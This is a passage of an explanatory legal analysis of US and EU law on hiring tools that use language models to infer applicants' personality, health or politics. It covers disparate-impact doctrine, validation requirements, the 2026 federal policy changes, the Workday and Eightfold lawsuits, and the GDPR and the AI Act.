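The *Principles* are professional standards, and ignoring them is not in itself illegal for a US employer. No general federal law requires a hiring test to work. Validity became a legal question through discrimination law. If a test rejects one protected group more often than another, the employer may have to prove that the test relates to the job. Since 2025, federal agencies have been dismantling their own rules on how to prove this, but the statute behind those rules has not changed, and applicants can still sue under it.

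### From a clause about tests to a duty to validate

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Some senators feared that it would outlaw ordinary aptitude tests, so Congress added a clause that lets employers act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test", provided that the test is not designed, intended or used to discriminate. The clause does not define "professionally developed", and it mentions only ability, so it is doubtful whether it covers personality scores.

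The Supreme Court interpreted the clause narrowly in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long kept Black workers in its worst-paid department. It already required a high-school diploma for better jobs, and on the day Title VII took effect, it added a written test. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate and neither was "significantly related to successful job performance". Lawyers call this kind of liability disparate impact.

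After *Griggs*, employers needed evidence that their tests were related to the job. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court found a paper mill's evidence inadequate. Shortly before trial, the mill had hired a psychologist to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' opinions of them. The scores predicted the opinions in only some groups of jobs, and the supervisors had compared employees without any clear standard of good work. The study also covered mostly experienced White workers in senior jobs, while the mill used the tests on younger, inexperienced and often Black applicants. Much of the research on language models has similar weaknesses, since it tests volunteers or existing staff and compares their scores with someone's impression of them.

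In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The Guidelines cover any procedure used to select staff. They explain how to recognise a disparate impact, which they call adverse impact, and how to validate a test that has one.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, partly to overturn a 1989 decision, *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, that had made these cases easier for employers to win. A case that gets as far as trial now has three steps:

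1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A warehouse that rejected forklift drivers for low conscientiousness scores would therefore need evidence at step two linking those scores to forklift driving. At step three, a rejected applicant might propose a structured interview or a driving test instead.

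The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or set different cut-offs, by race or sex. If a model rates men as less agreeable than women, the employer cannot add points to every man's score. The law is less clear on how far a vendor may retrain the model to make the two groups' scores more alike.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In *Griggs*, for instance, the Court cited census figures showing that 34 percent of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The ratio is 0.35, far below 0.8.

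The ratio ignores the number of applicants, so the Guidelines also allow for statistical significance. Here are three invented pools:

| White and Black applicants | Selection rates | Ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 100 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | Possibly: a gap this large would arise about one time in twelve |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | 30% and 21% | 0.70 | Almost certainly not |
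| 30,000 and 10,000 | 30% and 27% | 0.90 | Almost certainly not |

An employer could argue that the numbers in the first pool are too small to show a real difference, even though the pool falls below four-fifths. An applicant could argue that the third pool shows adverse impact despite being above four-fifths, because the difference is real and affects thousands of people.

A stricter cut-off makes a test more likely to fall below the four-fifths threshold. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. If an employer accepts half of the higher-scoring group, the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates drops to 0.8 when their average scores differ by 0.25 standard deviations. If it accepts only a tenth of that group, a difference of 0.12 is enough.

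An employer might select the most agreeable tenth of a pool with equal numbers of men and women. Based on the figures from Peters and Matz, it would select men at about 77 percent of the rate for women if it used the questionnaire, and 19 percent if it used GPT-4's ratings. Both are below the four-fifths threshold, but the employer would find the use of GPT-4's ratings much harder to defend.

### A conscientiousness score on three routes

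The Guidelines recognise three ways to validate a test. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives their definitions in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion that declared the Guidelines unlawful, and counts the items an employer must document for each.

| Route | What the employer must show | Items to document |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour | 34 |
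| Content | The test is representative of important aspects of performance on the job | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures characteristics that matter for successful performance | 25 |

Imagine that the warehouse has a language model score applicants' interview answers for conscientiousness, and that the scores have an adverse impact.

In a **criterion-related** study, the warehouse first analyses the job and chooses measures of good work, such as accidents, attendance and supervisors' ratings, then correlates the conscientiousness scores with those measures. Agreement with a personality questionnaire does not count, so most published evidence about language models and personality is of little use for this kind of study.

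Under the Guidelines, the correlation should ordinarily be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If the score's true validity for job performance is 0.10, the warehouse would need about 780 employees for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With a true validity of 0.20, it would need about 190. Liu's study of chatbot interviews had performance ratings for only 74 managers.

Few warehouses have 780 forklift drivers, so most could not run a study that large on their own. An employer can rely on a study done elsewhere if the people in it did substantially the same work, so a vendor could pool data from many clients. Under the Guidelines, an employer cannot substitute a test's reputation or its publisher's promotional literature for evidence of validity. A study of last year's model may not show whether a new version is valid if it scores the same answers differently.

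An employer can defend a test by its content if the test has applicants do part of the job, such as typing for typists or moving pallets around a marked course for drivers. The Guidelines don't allow this defense for tests that claim to measure traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership, so the warehouse cannot use it for the conscientiousness score. If the job were answering customers' letters, the warehouse could have applicants write a reply and score how well it dealt with the complaint. It could defend that score by content as a measure of the work, but would lose that defense if it called the score a measure of conscientiousness.

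**Construct.** Construct validation seems the natural route for a personality score, and it is closest to what Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. The warehouse has to show that conscientiousness matters in the job and that the model's score measures conscientiousness. Poor discriminant validity would be a serious weakness. The Guidelines also require evidence from criterion-related studies that the trait is connected to important work behaviour, so an employer who takes the construct route usually has to do criterion-related work as well.

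### No adverse impact, no duty to validate

The Guidelines do not require an employer to validate a test that has no adverse impact, even if the test is useless. For example, a program that scored applicants at random would select all groups at nearly the same rate in a large pool. Title VII does not forbid rejecting people at random, even though the employer loses good applicants by doing so.

The exemption is narrower in practice than it looks. As the Office of Legal Counsel points out, an employer often does not know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until someone compares its effects on different groups, and almost every procedure affects some groups more than others. But the comparison covers only protected groups. A model that underrates shy people, or people who write short answers, does not raise an issue under Title VII unless those people belong disproportionately to a protected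 group.

### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped disparate impact from their civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

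In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on June 9 that the interpretation was unconstitutional.

The opinion starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or press anyone else to do so. Almost any hiring standard produces unequal results, so an employer who can be held liable for those results has a reason to change them by taking race into account. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better and it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination. The opinion concludes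 that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and it reinterprets each step of the 1991 Act to match.

| Step | Guidelines and Act, as usually understood | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact | The applicant shows that a particular practice causes it; the four-fifths rule is a common test | The applicant must make a strong case on causation from the start of the suit |
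| Job-relatedness | The employer proves it, often with a validation study | Courts presume it unless the practice has no plausible connection with the job |
| Alternative | The applicant shows that the employer refused an effective practice with less impact | The alternative must work as well and cost no more, and reasonable doubt favours the employer |

The second change matters most for scores inferred by a language model. Conscientious drivers plausibly have fewer accidents, and under the opinion's standard that may be enough to defend a conscientiousness score. But it explains why an employer would care about the trait and gives no evidence that the score measures it. GPT-4.1 mini's extraversion scores in the pooled interviews had almost no correlation with self-reports, yet an employer could still give a plausible reason for wanting extraverted salespeople.

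The opinion's argument about the cost of compliance is stronger. It describes the documentation rules as incomprehensible to a typical employer and cites a 192-page handbook explaining them. A requirement that only the largest employers can meet with their own data is a burden, especially for the many firms that use ordinary tests in good faith. That burden might be a reason to simplify the rules or let employers rely more on shared studies, but the opinion goes much further.

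A group of former officials, including the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on July 1 with a statement that Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and gives no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers to make decisions based on race. They warn that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools that nobody has properly validated. Burrows's *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) says the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

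The former officials have the better argument about the statute's wording. The 1991 Act requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that the practice is already job-related. The Justice Department answers that courts should strain the wording a little to avoid striking the law down. That argument depends on whether the usual reading is unconstitutional, which the Supreme Court has not yet decided. The department's opinion draws support from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way, but that case was about electoral districts.

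### Which rules have gone and which remain

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed the Guidelines from its regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM stated in its announcement that federal agencies must still use procedures that are job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. The change has little direct effect on private employers.

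The EEOC's withdrawal would matter more to them. By October 2026, the agency had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes it as close to dropping the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Legal news services and law firms do not appear to have reported a final rescission by early December. The EEOC issued the Guidelines jointly with other agencies, so its withdrawal alone would not stop those agencies from using them.

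The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to stop collecting annual reports on the race and sex of employers' staff, but the vote did not itself end the requirement. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that disparate-impact analyses and validation studies need such data, according to Seyfarth. Calculating a selection rate requires records of who applied and who was hired.

None of this changes Title VII. Courts have often used the Guidelines, but they are agency guidance and never had the force of a statute. The June opinion does not bind courts either. Applicants must still file a charge with the EEOC before they sue, but they can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue it. States can also enforce their own laws. An employer who stops validating its tests now may have to defend that choice years later, before a judge who applies the 1991 Act as written.

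### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, may show how these rules apply to AI screening. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley alleges that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined the age claim. According to an order of the Northern District of California, they say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were turned down almost every time without an interview.

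Workday argued that it makes no hiring decisions. The court ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). If that ruling stands, a vendor cannot leave all responsibility for validation to its clients.

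In May 2025, the Northern District of California let the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* proceed provisionally as a collective action. The proposed group was everyone aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been denied a recommendation. The group could be very large, since Workday put the number of rejected applications at 1.1 billion, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). People had until March 7, 2026 to join.

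Three rulings followed that summer:

- On June 1, the judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot have them.
- On June 22, she let claims under California law proceed even for people who lived elsewhere and had applied for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.
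- On July 6, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists nothing later.

Appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that only existing employees can bring such age claims, so the question may well reach a higher court. The Justice Department's opinion does not directly affect this question, because it expressly does not address age discrimination. Employers also have an easier defence in age cases than under Title VII, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is a lower standard than business necessity.

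One claim that survived in June concerns attribute inference. A plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer alleges that the software can detect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, without receiving medical information. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that Workday had challenged only the plaintiff's right to add this claim, so the judge did not have to decide how convincing it was. Workday calls the allegations false. It says its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

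No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools have an adverse impact or are valid. The plaintiffs have to prove the impact first, and Workday's customers hold much of the evidence. According to a Northern District of California court order from around the start of 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers had received a customer list the previous October but had not yet demanded documents from any other company. Workday's internal bias tests are also protected from disclosure, so the plaintiffs may have to calculate the selection rates themselves.

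### New York City, Illinois, Colorado and California

State and city rules on automated hiring mostly require employers to tell applicants about a tool or to compare its results across groups. They seldom require evidence that the tool predicts job performance.

| Place | Notice to applicants | Bias audit | Proof of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | Yes, every year | No |
| Illinois | Yes | No | No set procedure |
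| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes, with reasons after a rejection | No | No |
| California | Yes, under privacy rules from January 2027 | No, but testing can help a defence | Yes, if the tool has an adverse impact |

New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use a tool that largely determines whom it hires or promotes only if an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also give candidates ten business days' notice and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess. The auditor calculates ratios like those in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the scores predict job performance, so a program that scored candidates at random would tend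 to produce ratios close to one.

The audit can also miss differences that matter in hiring. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If there are equal numbers of men and women and their average scores differ by 0.15 standard deviations, the published ratio of the lower share to the higher would be about 0.89. If an employer shortlisted only the top tenth, the ratio of the two selection rates would be about 0.77.

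Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended, and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected traits such as race. An older Illinois law requires employers who use AI to analyze video interviews to explain beforehand how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates, and to get the applicant's consent.

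Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year, including the systems' performance. These assessments would have come closer than the New York audit to testing whether a tool works. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027 and relies on notices, explanations, corrections of wrong data and human review.

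California comes closest to the traditional federal approach. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment-discrimination law covers automated systems. They require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, and they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a lawsuit. If a tool has an adverse impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The state's regulations also adopt the 1978 Guidelines by name, so the Guidelines would not automatically drop out of California law if the federal government rescinded them.

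From January 2027, California's privacy rules generally require businesses above a certain size to let people opt out of automated hiring decisions. An employer can refuse the opt-out if, among other things, it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer using a conscientiousness score with no demonstrated connection to the job would have trouble meeting these conditions, even if it selected applicants from every group at the same rate.

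## Laws that restrict the inference itself

Under Title VII, an employer has to show that a hiring score is related to the job only if the score has an adverse impact. Several other laws limit what a company may infer about a person or how it may use the result, and under most of them accuracy is no defence. For example, a US employer could not lawfully use a language model to detect depression from a job interview before making an offer, even if the model were perfectly accurate.

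### When a personality test is a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 forbids employers from giving applicants a medical exam before offering them a job. After an offer, an employer may require one if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take it. An applicant whose offer is withdrawn after the exam can tell that health was probably the reason.

The Act does not define "medical examination". The EEOC's guidance lists seven factors for deciding whether a test is one, including whether a health professional gives or interprets the test, whether it takes place in a medical setting and whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment. One factor can be enough to make a test a medical examination.

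The best-known case on personality tests is the Seventh Circuit's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). Rent-A-Center made employees who wanted a promotion take nine tests, according to *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006). The tests included about 500 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose psychiatric disorders. Three brothers who worked for the company sued. Rent-A-Center replied that it had used the questions only to measure personality traits, and the trial court accepted that this was not a medical examination.

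The Seventh Circuit disagreed. It accepted that an employer may test whether someone works well in groups, but the MMPI also scored people for "depression, hypochondriasis, hysteria, paranoia, and mania", as PLANSPONSOR quotes the opinion. The court held that the test was a medical examination because its purpose was at least partly to reveal mental illness, and because using it hurt the job prospects of people with mental disabilities. Earlier courts had looked mainly at who gave the test and where, according to *Personality Tests in Jeopardy*. That approach would exempt almost any software. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits.

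No clinician takes part when a language model scores a job interview, so under *Karraker* much would depend on what the score is meant to reveal. If the employer prompts the model to estimate a PHQ-8 depression score, that is very likely a medical examination. A neuroticism score is harder to classify. Psychologists did not develop Big Five questionnaires to diagnose anyone, but people who score high on neuroticism are more prone to depression and anxiety, so rejecting them would hurt the prospects of people with those conditions. The employer could reply that its interviewer asked only about work, while the MMPI included direct questions about symptoms such as hearing voices.

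A general-purpose model also isn't designed for one particular test, so an employer could turn a personality test of interview transcripts into a psychiatric one by editing the prompt. Researchers have scored both personality and psychological problems from the same one-minute diaries. Evidence that the scores are valid could count against the employer. Wright and colleagues reported that their personality scores predicted whether speakers had a mental health diagnosis, which supports the scores as measures of personality, but a rejected applicant could cite the same finding to argue that such scores reveal mental illness. Appeals courts do not appear to have ruled on a score of this kind.

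The ADA separately restricts tests that screen out people with disabilities, unless the tests are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used similar reasoning in a May 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Aon, a consultancy that sells hiring tests. The complaint covers a personality questionnaire called ADEPT-15, an AI-scored video interview and cognitive games. According to the ACLU, the questionnaire measures broad traits, such as liveliness and positivity, that are closely tied to autism, depression and anxiety and not clearly related to most jobs. The ACLU argues that Aon therefore deceived employers by marketing its tests as free of bias. Aon responded that its tests follow legal and professional guidelines. The commission does not appear to have announced any action.

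### Honesty scores and lie-detector laws

A 1988 federal law forbids most private employers from using lie detectors, which it defines as devices such as polygraphs and voice-stress analysers. A broader Massachusetts law covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" that an employer uses to detect deception or give an opinion about an applicant's honesty, according to JD Supra's *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection*. Job applications in Massachusetts must also state that lie-detector tests are unlawful.

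Brendan Baker applied for a supply-chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS in about January 2021 and recorded answers to interview questions on HireVue's platform. His lawsuit alleged that the platform scored applicants on competencies including "reliability, honesty, and integrity", according to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025). Baker said he would have refused the interview if he had known it was a lie-detector test.

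In February 2024, a federal judge let Baker's claim about the missing notice go ahead, rejecting CVS's arguments that applicants could not sue over the notice and that its absence had not harmed Baker. The judge did not have to decide whether an AI-scored interview is a lie detector. The case settled that July, and within two months Baker's lawyers had filed two more suits over the notice requirement, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). In a later suit over HireVue interviews at JPMorgan, the court ruled for the bank.

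The Massachusetts law is not limited to machines that measure the body, so it could apply to a language model that reads only a transcript. Whether it does may depend largely on which trait the employer asks the model to score. An "integrity" score looks like an opinion about honesty, while a conscientiousness score mostly concerns order and diligence. But when one model scores different traits from the same text, the scores are often correlated, so these two might rank applicants in nearly the same order.

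### Whether an applicant score is a consumer report

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 because companies were selling lenders and employers files on people's debts, drinking and marriages. The Act lets people see and challenge such reports but doesn't forbid them.

Under the Act, a "consumer report" can be any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", if a client will use it to decide on credit, insurance or employment. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. Before getting a report on an applicant, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document and obtain permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The agency must follow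 reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and investigate anything the person disputes.

In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. One of them, Erin Kistler, has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. She applied for jobs at PayPal through an Eightfold page in December 2025 and got no interview. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They have to show that the Act applies and that Eightfold did not follow it, but not that the scores are biased or inaccurate.

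Eightfold's "Match Score" runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. Citing a post by one of the company's engineers, the complaint describes three steps:

1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's CV and can recognise similar work under different titles.
2. The system calculates such things as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority and the resemblance to people who have done the job well.
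3. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these into a score for "likelihood of success".

The weak point, by the standards for psychological tests, is how "success" is defined. The complaint quotes marketing that lists interviews, offers and hires among the outcomes used for training. These outcomes record employers' decisions, so a model could predict them well by copying employers' preferences, whether or not those employers chose good workers.

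The complaint also alleges that Eightfold infers personality. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert". The plaintiffs point to Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences about people's "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". But that wording is weak evidence of what the software does, because it closely follows the definition of personal information in California's privacy law, which many companies copy into their policies. The claim that Eightfold collected Kistler's social media profiles and location data rests on "information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs have not yet proved it.

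Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates share intentionally or that its customers provide. In April 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCRA does not cover its software because the software is for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on August 4. She had not ruled by around the start of September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), and no later ruling seems to have been reported.

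Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, argues that Eightfold sells a tool. Polenberg reasons that a company that sells database software does not become a credit bureau when customers store personal data in it, and that an AI model produces a score only when someone prompts it. Polenberg says courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system, and that legislatures should fill any gap the old law leaves.

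The comparison with a database is not very convincing, because a database does not rank people, and the Act covers "evaluating" information as well as assembling it. A credit bureau also produces a report only when a lender asks for one. Eightfold's more promising argument concerns who gathered the information. If an employer puts its own interview transcripts into a language model with its own prompt, the model's developer looks much like a maker of office software. A vendor that adds information about the applicant from elsewhere looks more like a credit bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar distinction in 2024, when it issued guidance that a vendor could be covered if it used data from other employers or public sources to generate its scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the Act has not changed.

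If the plaintiffs win, companies could still score applicants, but applicants would get notice, a copy and a way to dispute errors. They could easily dispute a wrong job title, but it is much less clear how they would dispute a score of 2.5.

### Inferred traits in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that this includes opinions and assessments. A trainee accountant had asked to see a failed exam script, and the Court held that both the answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. A model's conscientiousness score is also an assessment, so it should count as personal data whether it is right or wrong. A note that a chatbot stores about a user should count too. A score linked only to a username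 also counts if someone could reasonably work out who the user is, and language models have made that easier to do.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other matters. A company may process this data only under a listed exception, such as explicit consent. Personality traits are not among the protected categories.

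In 2022, the Court held in Case C-184/20 that data get this extra protection even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly, through "comparison or deduction". The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation.

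Two later rulings are relevant to a language model's guesses, which are often wrong and never certain. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of users on other websites, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was seeking it. In a 2024 case about medicines sold online, it held that an order can be health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else, because a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer is enough.

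A guess about which party someone votes for, based on posts about trucks and brisket, is therefore very likely political data, even if it is wrong. An estimated depression score is health data. An extraversion score is ordinary personal data, and a neuroticism score again falls somewhere between the two. There is an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", but posting a brisket recipe does not make the poster's politics public.

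The GDPR also limits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

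In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, made an automated decision when it calculated the probability that someone would repay, if lenders relied heavily on the result. SCHUFA had argued that only the lenders made decisions. By the same reasoning, a company that scores job applicants could be responsible for the decision in Europe if recruiters rarely look past the top of its list, even if the employer makes the final choice. In the United States, Eightfold is still contesting whether credit-reporting law applies to it.

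People can also ask how such a decision was made. A phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand, and that a complicated formula would not do. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For a score inferred from text, a company could report how the score changes when one answer is left out. The reasons a language model gives when asked are a poorer explanation, since they may not reflect how it arrived at the score.

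### What it means to correct a probability

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, such as a wrong date of birth. In *Nowak*, the Court pointed out that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate cannot use the right to replace wrong exam answers with correct ones, because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew that day. But a candidate can object if the examiners mixed up two scripts.

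An inference is harder to challenge as inaccurate when it is only a probability. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give the example of a medical practice whose software puts a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. The classification is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops the disease, because it describes only a statistical risk. The patient can still add a statement to the record.

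Someone might challenge an inferred probability on at least three grounds:

- The text was not theirs, or the model misread it, as when it treats a joke as a confession.
- The model's probabilities are wrong in general. If it reports 70 percent for a group of people and only 40 percent of them have the trait, every one of those scores is too high.
- New evidence has made the old figure out of date.

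In the earlier example of screening for depression at a 5 percent base rate, a flagged person had a 23 percent chance of being depressed. If a doctor's equally accurate and independent assessment then finds that the person is not depressed, the chance falls back to 5 percent. The 23 percent figure was reasonable when the model produced it, but a company that kept it on file after the doctor's assessment would be storing an outdated figure.

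Personality scores are harder to dispute, because no record could show whether they are correct. A person can submit a questionnaire that shows them to be more agreeable than the model predicted, but the company can reply that people rate themselves too favorably. The only practical remedy may be to add a statement disputing the score, which will help only if someone reads it before making a decision.

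### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes software as high-risk if it filters job applications or evaluates candidates or employees. Providers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and state how accurate the system is. Meeting these duties doesn't prove that the system's judgments are valid, since a provider could report accuracy as agreement with trained raters.

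These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. The rules for hiring tools now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment left the Act's existing bans in place. Those bans have applied since February 2025, and several concern inferences.

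One provision of the Act forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. A police force could not, for example, use a language model to score people's agreeableness from their posts and list the low scorers as likely thieves. The Act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have done, so a more accurate model would not be exempt. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime based on verifiable facts.

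Another provision of the Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban therefore does not cover software that infers emotions only from the content of written text. For example, an employer may not use AI to detect anger in an applicant's voice, but this ban does not prevent it from transcribing the recording and using a model to detect anger in the words.

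A similar ban covers using biometric data to deduce someone's politics, religion, race or sexual orientation. The table shows how the two EU laws would probably treat different inferences about a job applicant.

| Inference | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, from interview answers | Ordinary personal data | High-risk |
| Depression, from the same answers | Health data | High-risk |
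| Party, from old forum posts | Political data | High-risk |
| Anger, from a transcript | Usually ordinary personal data | High-risk |
| Anger, from the voice | Usually ordinary personal data | Banned |
| Party, from the face | Political data | Banned |

Faces and voices are hard to change or hide, which is one reason to treat them more strictly than text. But an applicant who loses a job over a guess about their mood is harmed just as much if the guess came from their writing. Written words can also reveal at least as much as a face or voice. In the video-interview study by Hickman and colleagues, several of the strongest clues to personality were verbal.

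### Regulating inferences rather than data

Most privacy law began as rules about who may collect, share or delete records. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, argues that these rules no longer protect people, because a model can derive a sensitive fact from harmless ones. People cannot consent to an inference they cannot foresee, or delete one that a company never stored as a record. Ogbogu proposes that privacy laws cover inferred information and that companies audit what their models can infer and publish the results.

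In the *Beyond PII* survey, people did little better than chance at predicting a model's inferences, which supports the point about consent. Ogbogu goes too far in calling predictions of mental health, politics and income reliable, since income in particular has proved hard to guess. But the argument doesn't depend on reliability, because a wrong guess about depression can lead to someone losing a job as easily as a right one.

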